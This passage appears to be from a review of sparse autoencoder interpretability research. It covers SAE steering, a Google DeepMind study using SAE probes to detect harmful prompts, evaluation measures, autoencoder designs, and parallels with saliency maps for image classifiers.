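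Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain some of the SAEs' weakness. When they used labeled texts to choose the latent, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. They had chosen the latents for detection, though, so others might steer better. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply, claims in its subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". It uses data from Stack Exchange forums and AxBench's ratings for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

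### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's safety training). Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

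A linear probe on all the activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

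Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. They also found that SAEs were useful for finding formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, which they then removed. Removing these differences may also have helped the linear probes, which could have learned them as a shortcut.

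The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and negative results from other groups. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from one of those groups, found that SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also match the probes' apparent advantages in finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

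### Better measures and better autoencoders

Smith and colleagues object to giving every latent equal weight when averaging description scores, because a few vague latents may account for most of the activity. Suppose 90 latents score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 10,000, while 10 latents score 0.5 and are each active on one in 100. The ordinary average is 0.86, but weighting by how often each latent is active gives 0.53. Heap and colleagues' measure of spread over tokens addresses a different weakness by separating latents for single words from more general ones.

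Without better measures, it is hard to tell whether a new autoencoder design is an improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that newer designs reconstruct activations more accurately, but that this may be a poor guide to their usefulness. Smith and colleagues saw promise in Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce how much a latent for a specific concept takes over the role of a more general one. Yet this design was among the three that recovered few of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial directions. Those directions were active independently of one another, so the experiment may not have shown the benefit of a design meant for related concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest requiring any new design to clearly outperform their frozen versions.

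### What carries over from images

Image classifiers and language models both preserve some structure in their input even when their weights are random. An untrained convolutional filter can still mark edges, and an untrained transformer can still give each word a consistent vector. A recognizable outline in a saliency map or an easily described latent is therefore evidence of learning only if it differs from what a random model produces.

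But similar results from trained and random models are weaker evidence against SAEs than against saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared individual maps of the same photograph, whereas Heap and colleagues had to train a new SAE for each version of the model and compared average scores, which can agree even when the latents are different. The equivalent for images would be finding that people rate maps from trained and random networks as equally clear. This would show the ratings to be a poor test, but the maps themselves could still differ.

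The specific faults of saliency methods don't apply to explanations of language models either. Guided backpropagation deletes negative signals, and an SAE has no similar step. Multiplying by the input caused less trouble for text in Kokhlikyan and colleagues' comparison.
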